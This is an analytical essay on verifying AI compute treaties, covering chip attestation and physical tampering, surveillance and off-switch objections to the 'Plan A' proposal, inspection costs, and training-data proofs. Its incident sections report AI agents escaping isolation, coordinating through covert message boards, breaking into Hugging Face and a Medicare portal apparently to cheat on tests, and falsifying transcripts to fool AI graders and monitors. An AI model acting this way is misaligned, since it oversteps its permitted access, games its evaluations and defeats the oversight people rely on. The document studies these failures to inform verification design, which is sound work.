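The owner of a data centre can physically tamper with its chips, which a remote hacker cannot do. For instance, an attacker can disturb a chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks a firmware signature, so that it accepts altered firmware. Researchers have also repeatedly broken the protected areas in Intel's processors. As of April 2025, Nvidia did not claim that its confidential computing could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best existing enclosures.

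Ansari replies that verification hardware only has to make cheating expensive or leave evidence of it, as nuclear safeguards do. A state laboratory might open one chip and extract its key, but doing the same to thousands without leaving traces would be very difficult. Since a large training run needs thousands of chips, this argument works well against attacks that must be repeated on each one. It is weaker against a flaw in the firmware or design, because an attacker who finds one can use it on every chip of that type. Manufacturers can patch firmware, but not the silicon of chips they have already sold.

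### Chips without these features

New designs will not change the millions of AI chips already in use. The estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years covers only how long older chips will matter for frontier development. Under a fixed limit on training compute, they remain a concern for longer. By Shavit's figures, about 300 H100 chips running at peak speed for a year could do 10²⁵ FLOP, and they could still do so after newer chips overtake them.

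Petrie and Aarne suggest using attestation software on existing chips as a temporary measure, backed by tamper evidence, intelligence and independent sensors. Chips too old for attestation would need a retrofitted processor or other monitoring. A treaty signed in the next few years would therefore have to rely on inspections, taps and meters for much of the world's computing, even if FlexHEG worked as planned.

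## The case against monitoring computation

Many critics worry more that these methods will work and be misused than that they will fail. A government that can see what thousands of chips are doing might use that access to watch its citizens, put pressure on a rival or steal a model.

Much of the recent dispute concerns Plan A, a deal between the United States and China proposed in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026). The two countries would delay superintelligence, AI that is smarter than people in every way, until 2040. Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on the plan, lists its rules for AI chips in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and submit to inspections. Data centres that train models would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they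 run the code they claim to. Eventually, software on the chips would let either government halt them at any time. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the United States could be confident that at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips were in audited sites.

### Reporting violations and stopping them

Verification produces evidence that someone has broken a rule, but stopping them requires enforcement. A system that can only report violations gives its controller much less power than one that can also switch chips off.

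In August 2025 the chip maker Nvidia rejected proposals for hardware that could disable chips remotely. It pointed out in its post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that its chips are also used in medical scanners, air-traffic systems and self-driving cars. Nvidia wrote that such a switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" (quoted in GamingOnLinux, *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs*, 2025).

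Nvidia has since accepted some reporting. In November 2026 it said that certain cloud companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software to show where their chips are, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would go further by requiring chip makers to track advanced chips and notify the government if they suspected that prohibited users had obtained them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible,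 Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress had not yet passed. The bill would reveal where chips are but would not disable them. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, which would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting.

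| Proposal | What it reports | Can it stop or restrict chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit's snapshots and inspections | Past training runs | No |
| Cankaya's network taps | Fingerprints of the chips' traffic | No |
| Chip Security Act | Location of chips | No |
| Foster's planned bill | Whether a chip has a licence | Yes, chips would need a licence to operate |
| Scher and Thiergart's bandwidth limits | Nothing necessarily | Yes, they slow all large training permanently |
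| FlexHEG | Compliance with agreed rules | In some versions |
| Plan A | Location, size of training runs, code | Yes, either government could halt the chips |

### From a few large runs to ordinary computing

A common objection is that monitoring designed for a few dangerous training runs will spread to everything people do with computers. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by thezvi, quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who argues that Plan A violates the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments to the American constitution, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. Naam accepts that the plan is meant to prevent authoritarianism but calls the result "a recipe for authoritarianism". The piece also quotes the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok, who objects to large sacrifices of property rights while the risks and solutions remain unclear.

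*AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains how the spread could happen. Plan A would let governments tap the readable text that goes in and out of AI models. The plan forecasts that almost the whole economy will depend on AI, so the taps would cover business plans, political strategy and private advice. It offers some users "zero data retention", which means the AI company keeps no record of their questions and answers. But the essay reports that this service would be capped worldwide at the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and a weaker, probabilistic version at that of 100 million. The equivalent of up to 100 billion chips could run without either protection. If all three reached their caps, about 0.1 per cent of the computing power would be protected.

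Large companies would also have to stop producing new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that wants privacy can currently run such a model on its own servers. The essay compares this option to strong encryption, which benefits even people who rarely use it. If enough ordinary people use it, doing so does not look suspicious, and others can switch to it when they need to.

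Shavit designed his system to avoid this problem. It covers only specialised data-centre chips, and he considers policing people's own computers ethically unacceptable. He also counts the system's inability to detect small training runs as a protection, because this limits what an authoritarian government could do with it. Baker and colleagues likewise restrict their methods to uses of thousands of chips over several months.

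Alexander defends Plan A by comparing it to American rules on controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register, submit to inspections and protect their stock from theft. Doctors and patients put up with forms, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages, but the United States has not become a surveillance state. He expects chip rules to be easier to enforce because there are fewer chip factories. A laptop would need no licence, since an H100 costs about $40,000 and training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers.

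The comparison works well for registering chips but less well for tapping their output. A pharmacy's records show who bought a medicine, whereas a tap could capture what a patient asked an AI model about it. The medicine rules also cover individual patients, whose purchases go into a database that every doctor in the state can consult. Under Plan A, consumer hardware could eventually be restricted too. Plan A suggests tradable production limits or redesigned chips that cannot train AI if production seems likely to reach about twice its current level, which would happen in the mid-2030s at present growth rates.

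Even if the rules covered only training, verifiers would have to look at ordinary use, because measuring reinforcement learning requires finding out which generated text goes to customers and which goes back into training. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, conceded in reply to the essay that Plan A would still work without the ban on open-weight models and with much more zero data retention. This suggests that the plan's most intrusive parts are optional, but it also supports the essay's complaint that governments could drop the privacy rules and keep everything else.

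### Control of the off-switch

Plan A deliberately lets each state destroy the other's computing, though it would lose its own as well. This "mutually assured compute destruction" is meant to deter both sides from breaking the deal. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that a state could use this ability just as well for other purposes. If China came to depend less on AI chips than the United States, it might gain by shutting down both countries' computing. Radar can show that a rival has launched missiles, but experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. The plan has no agreed procedure for settling such a disagreement, so the two leaders would have to bargain under threat.

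Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that vulnerable data centres could make a crisis worse. Submarines carrying nuclear missiles can survive a first attack, so their owner can wait. A government that expects to lose its data centres has a reason to seize or destroy its rival's first. Friedman reports that Plan A itself puts the chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 per cent, and the switches would still be in place if that happened.

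Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more sympathetic. In comments that thezvi reproduces, he argues that a switch that stops everyone's computing, including its owner's, concentrates less power than one that lets its owner punish chosen opponents. This answers part of the worry about selective abuse, but it doesn't address the case where one side has much less to lose from a general shutdown.

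Baker and colleagues recommend caution with any verification device that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action. Plan A instead lets either government act alone, so each could threaten the other's economy by ordering a shutdown. If both had to approve, a state that was cheating could block the shutdown. Giving other countries the deciding vote would avoid that deadlock, but according to the essay, neither China nor the United States is likely to accept being outvoted.

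I think this is a good reason to keep the two functions apart, at least at first. If inspections show that a state has broken the agreement, its rival can resume its own training or impose sanctions without a switch in anyone's chips. Friedman points out that the parties would still have to trust the inspectors, the standards of evidence and the body that settles disputes. Verification would therefore remain political, since whoever controls these can use them to accuse a rival or clear a friend.

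### Records that thieves would want

Friedman warns that a state could use inspections to gather intelligence. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification without proper restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise power.

A verification rule might require developers to keep every checkpoint from a training run, which would leave more copies to steal. Today they can delete most old checkpoints. A thief would need only one copy from late in the run, and a single 44 TB hard drive could hold 22 copies of a model with 1 trillion parameters.

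The usual reply is that the verifier doesn't need to hold these records, since the developer keeps them in Shavit's and Cankaya's designs and the verifier gets only hashes. Baker and colleagues add that the monitoring devices need extensive vetting. Data centres would also have to be very secure against hackers to pass inspection under Plan A, and that security might make theft harder than it is now.

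These safeguards should work better against theft by the verifier than against theft by others. A disloyal employee or a foreign intelligence agency could still steal the developer's own archive. Deleting old records after a few months would reduce the risk, but it would also prevent the verifier from rechecking them later with better software. The safeguards are at an early stage. According to Friedman, Plan A's own assessment is that work on reporting integrity and on blocking leaks through physical signals has not started or is not on track.

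### What a compute limit buys

A state could accept every safeguard and still doubt that monitoring is worthwhile, because the amount of computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, as supporters of monitoring acknowledge. Shavit notes that nobody can reliably predict a model's practical abilities from the scale of its training, and that his system would become less useful if large runs stopped producing the most advanced models. Small models can do serious harm, for instance by recognising targets for terrorists' drones. Baker and colleagues say that proving a model used fewer than a given number of operations does not show that the limit addresses the original danger.

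Some critics see little danger that a limit would prevent. Naam thinks runaway improvement in AI is improbable because he expects steeply diminishing returns, though he says that evidence of a rapid takeoff and loss of control would change his mind. Tabarrok doubts that researchers could have used a pause in 2023 to learn how to make Anthropic's later model Mythos safe, because safety research has advanced alongside more capable models. These arguments apply more to slowing AI development than to measuring computation, but a treaty's benefits depend on both.

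Buterin thinks this disagreement about future AI explains much of the dispute. He would side with the critics if he were confident AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to Plan A if he were confident superintelligence would arrive in 2030. Because he is unsure, he suggests agreeing in advance on events, such as unemployment above 25 per cent, that would make both sides more open to a slowdown. thezvi replies that governments often ignore such events when they happen.

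A better rule could use computation to decide which models to inspect more closely, and then test what those models can do or examine their data. Shavit's system would allow this. But a rule that targets the danger more directly requires the verifier to see more, which tends to make the monitoring harder to limit. A FLOP limit may need only coarse measurements, whereas a rule about forbidden uses requires someone to read what models write.

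In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want governments to develop verification technology now but avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse. If slowing AI development became necessary, they would tie the slowdown to how far AI had automated AI research, not to a fixed amount of computation. That automation is closer to the danger they fear, but a verifier would find it harder to measure than chip-hours.

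### How cheaper inspection changes the objections

Falling computing prices weaken the objection that monitoring is expensive. Alexander guesses that Plan A's rules would raise chip prices by a few per cent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30 per cent a year. At that rate, falling prices would cancel out a 3 per cent increase in about a month. Although cheaper inspection would not make an off-switch any safer, it might spread control more widely, because smaller countries could afford to check the evidence themselves instead of relying on Washington or Beijing.

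Cheaper storage strengthens the objection about ordinary computing. Storing a year of the text that a large data centre produces for customers would cost only about $5 per chip, so cost would not stop a government from keeping everyone's conversations with AI models. Cheap drives also raise the risk of theft by encouraging inspectors to demand more copies and keep them longer.

Cheaper computing lowers the cost of checks, but it also means a fixed compute threshold covers more developers whose models pose little danger. Raising the threshold could miss smaller runs that better algorithms have made dangerous. A treaty would therefore need a procedure for changing the threshold. It would also need legal limits on what inspectors may collect and how long they may keep it.

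## Whether cheap collection makes inspection cheap

Collection means capturing and storing information, and it gets cheaper as hardware does. Inspection means gaining access to that information, interpreting it and reaching a finding that others accept, so much of its cost depends on people and what they can agree on. A verifier with a complete record of a training run would still have to interpret it, as would a government that kept everyone's conversations with AI models.

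| Step towards a finding | What has to happen | What the cost mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | A device or program records what the chips did | Hardware, and trust in whoever installs it |
| Storage | Someone keeps the record and guards it | Hardware and guards |
| Access | The owner lets the verifier examine confidential records | Trust and negotiation |
| Interpretation | A person or an AI model works out what the record means | Computing for routine checks, skilled people for the rest |
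| Settlement | Both sides agree what an anomaly means | Agreement |

Falling hardware prices have reduced the cost of capture, storage and routine interpretation, but they do little to reduce the cost of access or settlement. Once storage is a tiny part of the cost of a finding, halving its price hardly changes the total.

Intelligence agencies faced this problem long before AI. In 2002 a joint inquiry by the intelligence committees of the US Congress found that the National Security Agency had intercepted messages between 8 and 10 September 2001 that hinted at a coming terrorist attack. The agency had collected the messages faster than it could read them, and did not translate them until after the attacks of 11 September. They were vague, so prompt translation might not have helped.

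### What it costs to read a record

The drives to store the example model's training corpus of 30 trillion tokens cost about $2,400. Having an AI model read the corpus once would cost $3 million at $0.10 per million tokens and $60 million at $2, which is 1,250 to 25,000 times as much as the drives.

Those two prices are assumptions for a small model and a large one, but they can be checked against hardware costs. Reading needs only the forward pass, so a model with 10 billion parameters would need 6 × 10²³ FLOP to read the corpus, costing about $1.6 million at Beam's rate. An inspector model as large as the dense example model would need a third of the computation used to train the example model, which would cost about $160 million.

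As with re-execution, that fraction stays the same however cheap computing becomes. The verifier saves money only if small models become good enough to do the reading.

People could not do it at all. At 250 words a minute, reading the corpus would take about 750,000 working years.

Reading only a random 0.1 per cent of the data reduces the cost of using the model to between $3,000 and $60,000. Like random re-runs, sampling is better suited to checking rules about large shares of the data than to finding a few documents. If the corpus contained 100 forbidden documents, the sample would miss all of them about 90 per cent of the time. Other checks don't require a model to read the data. A program can compare hashes, count tokens or repeat a training step and get an exact answer, so cheap collection helps most with rules that can be checked this way.

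An investigation costs far more than a single reading. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the inquiry into the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many millions of tokens long. AI agents did most of the reading and used about $400,000 worth of computing.

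If the transcripts averaged 5 million tokens (an assumed figure), the investigation cost about $60 per million transcript tokens, 30 times the higher price above. That includes the cost of having analysis agents compare the transcripts with one another and with more than 70,000 messages and files. Nobody would investigate a whole training corpus so closely, but at that rate it would cost about $1.8 billion, more than three times as much as the $500 million run. OpenAI eventually let the researchers process up to 400 million tokens a minute, which METR considered unusually fast. At that speed, reading the corpus once would take 52 days.

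### What OpenAI recorded and did not notice

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether its agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, could exploit known software flaws. The agents found that they could leave one another messages in Artifactory, an internal store from which they were allowed to install software, and they used flaws in the store to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for ways to cheat on the test. On 20 July OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents.

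A lack of records was not the main reason for the delay. According to OpenAI's technical report, around 26 May one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the network. Responders traced the activity to the test and found that agents were using the store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop. On 5 July, after heavy traffic had crashed the store, responders discovered that intruders had gained administrator rights over it, took it offline and fixed the flaw they knew about. The managers in charge of incident response still did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

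Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice warning signs and to act on them. Failure to act seems to describe 27 June better, because the responders understood much of what was happening and judged it harmless.

OpenAI also had programs that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it used them mainly on internal coding work, not on research tests. It now says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI made the estimate after learning what to look for, and it does not report how many false alarms this monitoring would have raised.

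Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face could identify the source of the attack from its own records, although both had captured important parts of it. Comparing the two companies' records settled the matter. On 19 July another security alarm led OpenAI to files that its agents had stored on an outside service. The files included passwords and keys for Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's software store in its logs.

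Another intrusion took longer to discover. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI found the activity in August, while reviewing its models' past behaviour, and told the government on 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay in telling the government to "validating and investigating the facts". The government will investigate why its own systems failed to detect the agent, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

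Even public records can go unread. Fortune (2026) reported in September that independent researchers had attributed more than 15,000 edits on a little-used German programming wiki to AI agents. The agents had reportedly used the wiki for about two months to exchange tips on cheating and avoiding human monitors. About half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI.

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) in August that he did not understand why leading AI companies failed to analyse their agents' logs, which he considered a basic part of monitoring. More storage would not have helped in any of these cases. But they are an imperfect guide to how a verifier would perform, because OpenAI's staff were running experiments and had no particular reason to suspect a violation. An inspector checking a distrusted rival against a written rule would look much harder.

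### Permission to look

OpenAI already had the Hugging Face transcripts on its machines, but outside researchers needed three visits over more than two weeks to obtain a reasonably complete set. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out gaps, it supplied 1,196, some of them repeats, which it found with a simpler search for use of the message board. OpenAI also decided which dates the investigation would cover, could remove confidential information from the published report, and allowed the report to quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning.

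METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions the report notes, and it praises the company's cooperation. A rival state would probably bargain harder over each of these terms.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, suggests having software rather than people examine the secrets, because human inspectors may remember and pass on anything they see. Both sides can read a program line by line in advance and confirm that it will output only what they have agreed. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has demonstrated the approach with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute by running jointly inspected code on private data from more than one organisation. Harack thinks existing confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models. He would not rely on it to protect state secrets from the United States or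 China, and instead proposes a highly secure data centre that both sides oversee.

If this worked, the parties would bear most of the cost of access once, when they negotiated the programs and built the site, and each later check would be cheap. This approach suits questions that the parties can foresee, but METR's researchers had to keep revising theirs. They thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage in a joint project, and learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name. A fixed program could not have corrected a misunderstanding like that, so unusual cases will probably still need people with wider access.

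### AI models as inspectors

AI models can read far more than people can. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 150 hours to read one transcript of 3 million tokens, and there were 1,300 transcripts. METR concluded that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the available time without AI.

However, the analysis agents made errors that were hard to spot. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave the change a harmless description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive.

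The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which the researchers then had to check. Better instructions reduced some of the errors, but METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them.

People can check some of this work by sampling. The researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. They also checked their estimates of when 20 actions took place against the exact times, which OpenAI retrieved. Such tests show whether a collection is complete or a measurement is accurate, but they are less useful for judging whether a summary of an agent's motives is fair.

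AI inspectors may be more dependable on narrower tasks. Cankaya describes a prototype by Hausenloy and Li in which an AI model uses measurements such as power and memory use to classify a chip's work as training or serving customers. *Agentic Witnessing* lets an AI auditor read private files but answer only true, false, unsure or error. This protects the owner's secrets and gives the auditor less room to write a misleading account, but it also makes the answer harder for others to question.

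OpenAI tested an AI reviewer on transcripts from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. The company calls these experiments preliminary. The report does not include how often the reviewer flags harmless work, which a verifier also needs to know.

An inspected party can also try to fool the inspector. *Agentic Witnessing* names prompt injection as a danger, which means planting text in a record so that the AI reader follows it as an instruction. The agents that attacked Hugging Face expected an AI model to grade their transcripts and tried hard to mislead it. They found a way to make a transcript show a command other than the one they had run. METR found these substitutions, all small and easy to spot, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and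 monitors see, so the two reports may be describing different records. Either way, a hash would not solve the problem, because it only protects against changes made after the record is complete. A verifier would need a separate record from a device that the agents could not reach, such as a network tap.

Rival states would also have to decide whose model to use for the analysis. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI provided the computing for free and had to switch off safety filters that interfered with the analysis. METR saw no sign that the model lied but could not rule it out. Hugging Face investigated the same attack with GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*.

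An open model would let each side run its own copy and confirm that both copies give the same answer. But whoever trained it could have hidden a backdoor that makes it overlook certain violations, and comparing copies wouldn't reveal this because they would all overlook the same ones. Each side could use its own model instead, but the models would sometimes disagree, and in Cankaya's design no finding leaves the evaluation site unless the results match. If two models each misjudged 1 per cent of harmless records, independently of each other, they would disagree about 20,000 times in a million checks of such records a day. The parties would need a rule for these cases, or would have to use AI judgement for only a small number of checks.

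### False alarms and what they mean

Cankaya expects a verification system to screen millions of pieces of work a day, even with sparse sampling. At a million checks a day, a method that wrongly raises an alarm once in 100,000 checks would produce ten false alarms a day. If one check in ten million involved a real violation and the method caught them all, it would raise one true alarm every ten days for every 100 false ones, so about 99 per cent of alarms would be false.

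The Hugging Face inquiry took three researchers a total of 18 working days on site. Investigating all 3,650 alarms as thoroughly would occupy about 300 people all year, slightly more than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Most alarms would be much simpler than the Hugging Face incident, but someone would have to check them to confirm that.

A hash mismatch looks the same whether it was caused by cheating, a stray particle that flipped a bit in memory, or a mistake in the inspection software. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. If the verifier accepts "malfunction" as an excuse, a cheat has less to fear, but if it treats every fault as a violation, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement. He cites the overconfident claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

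He proposes that the parties test the system before using it, to learn which false alarms are common and what causes them. He also proposes that they agree in advance on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that reliably ends with a finding of either technical error or bad faith. He does not specify the steps because they are partly a political matter.

One possible series of steps would start by repeating the check on different machines, which discloses no further information. If the mismatch remained, the prover would have to submit the neighbouring records to the evaluation site. Inspectors could then examine the hardware, and people would question staff or read some of the original data only as a last resort. If the repeat alone cleared 99 per cent of the alarms, about 36 a year would be left, and three full-time investigators could give each the attention that the Hugging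 Face incident received. Graded disclosure therefore saves labour as well as protecting secrets. It works only if the prover cannot stop the process partway, so the agreement would have to count a refusal at any step as a violation.

Counting alarms can also help detect cheating when nobody can explain each alarm individually. If honest errors cause alarms at random, ten a day on average, the yearly total will usually fall within about 60 of 3,650. A prover whose cheating caused one extra alarm a day would add 365 over a year, and the excess would begin to stand out after about three months. This method depends on a stable error rate, which any software update could change. It would also miss a violation that happened only once.

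OpenAI now expects staff to pause work when its monitors raise one of the most serious alarms, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule would probably have stopped the work behind the 27 June alarm, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real. A company can impose such a rule because it controls its own experiments. A treaty body would need the other state's consent to pause anything, and with ten false alarms a day it would interrupt a lot of honest work.

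### Reading the archive years later

A verifier does not have to understand a complete record straight away, because newer software can recheck it later, as Cankaya proposes. OpenAI's own reviews offer some support for this. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed millions of records of its models' past work and found that agents had used improvised message channels during training as well, and that in one training run their attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more frequent over time. OpenAI already had the records but did not search them for this behaviour until it knew what to look for. The Medicare intrusion also came to light in a later review.

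Waiting also makes reading cheaper. If the cost halves every 21 months, a reading that costs $60 million today will cost $15 million in three and a half years. Keeping the corpus until then requires only a few thousand dollars' worth of drives, plus guards, and would let the verifier later run a search that it cannot yet afford or does not yet know how to do.

I think the best argument for collecting first is that a verifier can correct a poor interpretation later but cannot recover something that nobody captured. METR's researchers ran into such gaps within weeks of the attack. Most of their transcripts lacked small parts, the agents had sometimes communicated through channels outside the collection, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the time of every action with the time and computing available. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep documentation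 of the system and information about the tools the agent used, in addition to activity logs, since investigators may not be able to make sense of the logs without them.

A late finding can justify sanctions or end an agreement that one side has been breaking, but it cannot stop a forbidden model from being used in the meantime. A verifier would therefore still need to check random samples promptly, and could search the archive later for what those checks missed.

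## Whether training data can be checked without disclosure

Developers guard their training data because it is valuable and may include private or copyrighted text. How much of it an inspector needs to examine depends on the claim being checked. An inspector may be able to show that a developer used a certain book with one good test, such as getting the model to recite several pages. Showing that the developer did not use the book requires a complete account of everything that shaped the weights, including the pre-training corpus, the starting weights, every later round of training, and any text written by other models that had trained on the book.

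Most rules about dangerous data are bans or upper limits, so checking compliance requires proof that a developer did not use the data or exceed the limit, which is harder than proving that it used certain data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists verifying that a developer did not train on given data as a problem for future research. Public summaries of training data, such as those the European Union requires, do little to help because a developer can leave data out of them.

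### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof of training data as a procedure that convinces a verifier that a declared dataset produced a particular set of weights. In the paper's version, the developer first commits to the dataset by hashing every item, joining the hashes to a random number and hashing the result. This gives a seed that determines the random starting weights and the order in which the model trains on the data.

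Changing one character of one document gives a different seed and an unrelated data order. A developer who wants to declare a false dataset would therefore have to find one whose order happens to fit the real checkpoints, and the only known way to do that is trial and error.

The verifier then tests whether the checkpoints fit the declared order. Language models briefly predict text they have just trained on better than similar text they have not trained on. The test measures this as

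memorisation of a text = average loss on held-back text − loss on that text

If the declaration is true, memorisation of each stretch of data should jump at the next checkpoint and then slowly fade.

The same measurement can reveal omissions. Suppose the verifier ranks the held-back texts by how much the model's memorisation of them changed between two checkpoints, and notes the range of the lowest tenth. Any declared texts the developer skipped should behave like held-back ones, so about a tenth of them should fall in this range. If only 2 per cent of the declared texts fall in it, the developer can have skipped at most about a fifth of them.

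Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints. They also tested published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters. Sampling 1 per cent of the data was enough to distinguish honest stretches of training from ones with 5 per cent of the data missing. The tests took 1.3 per cent of the computation used for training, not counting any re-runs. Memorisation was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when each update changes the weights less.

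Additions are much harder to detect, because the verifier can't measure memorisation of a text it doesn't have. The researchers added 50 per cent more web text, or 5 per cent more computer code, to one stretch of training. The memorisation test did not detect the additions, but the weights moved unusually far during that stretch, and re-running it revealed the extra data. A cheat could avoid the unusual movement by leaving out as much declared data as it adds, though the test for omissions might then detect what was left out.

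According to the paper, a modest amount of data added to a few stretches of training would escape detection, so the method cannot yet find copyright violations or planted backdoors. A developer might also hide added data by temporarily using smaller weight updates than it reported. The method does not solve the problem of disclosure, because the verifier receives the data, weights and code.

Later work moved towards checking during training. In *PoTS* (2025), an auditor checks individual training steps against the declared data and settings by measuring how the model's last layer responds to small changes in its input. *PoTS* reports that this made backdoors much less effective, even when up to 10 per cent of the data contained triggers.

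*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that runs beside the training software and signs a record of every update, with fingerprints of the data batch and of the weights before and after. The program replays about 1 per cent of the updates, chosen at random, to confirm that the declared procedure gives the recorded result. The weight fingerprint is quick to compute because it combines the weights into a much smaller set of numbers. To change the weights without changing these numbers, a cheat would have to alter many weights at once, which a replay should reveal. A second fingerprint of the data lets a verifier check whether a given piece of text appears in the record.

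This method caught additions that the 2023 memorisation tests could not reliably detect. On a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19 per cent longer and used 11 per cent more memory. But if only replay can expose the cheating, the chance of catching it is 95 per cent for 300 false updates and 1 per cent for a single one.

The practical version also relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge its behaviour or extract its code. That may be reasonable for a public ranking of research models, their main use for it, but a state could put far more effort into breaking the program. The scheme also still requires disclosure for some checks. A verifier with only the finished weights and the record can check for undeclared additions, but needs the training data to catch a developer who falsely claims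 to have left a text out.

### What the finished model reveals

A verifier without records can test only the finished model. Membership inference tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a particular text, usually by measuring how well it predicts that text. Researchers evaluate these tests by AUC, the chance that a text from the training data gets a higher score than a text from outside it. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

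Several early tests scored about 0.8, but many of them compared old texts that the model had trained on with texts written after its training. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a program can score highly on such a comparison without querying the model, just by recognising newer writing.

Membership inference gives weaker results in fairer comparisons. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried one of the strongest known methods, which compares the suspect model with many others trained with and without the text. They trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters. When models trained on each text once, as is usual in large runs, the AUC never reached 0.7. Repeating the data made detection easier, and for a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.62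 to 0.74 when the model trained twice on half as much text.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on OLMo 2, a family of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and fully public training data. It matched the texts inside and outside the training data by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. The best methods had an average score of 0.68. One of them, among the simplest tested, compares the model's prediction error on a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. Detection improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then levelled off. Deliberately mismatching the two sets of texts changed scores by up to 0.42.

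An AUC of 0.68 is far too low to support an accusation about one document. If the scores of used and unused texts follow bell curves of equal width, a test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of unused texts would correctly flag only about 5 per cent of used ones. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that tests also tend to flag texts that closely resemble those in the training data, so an accused developer could discredit an auditor by demonstrating such errors.

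*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) raises a deeper objection. Measuring how often a test wrongly indicates that a developer used a disputed text requires training the same model without that text and running the test on it. An outsider cannot do this for a commercial model, and other texts are an unreliable substitute.

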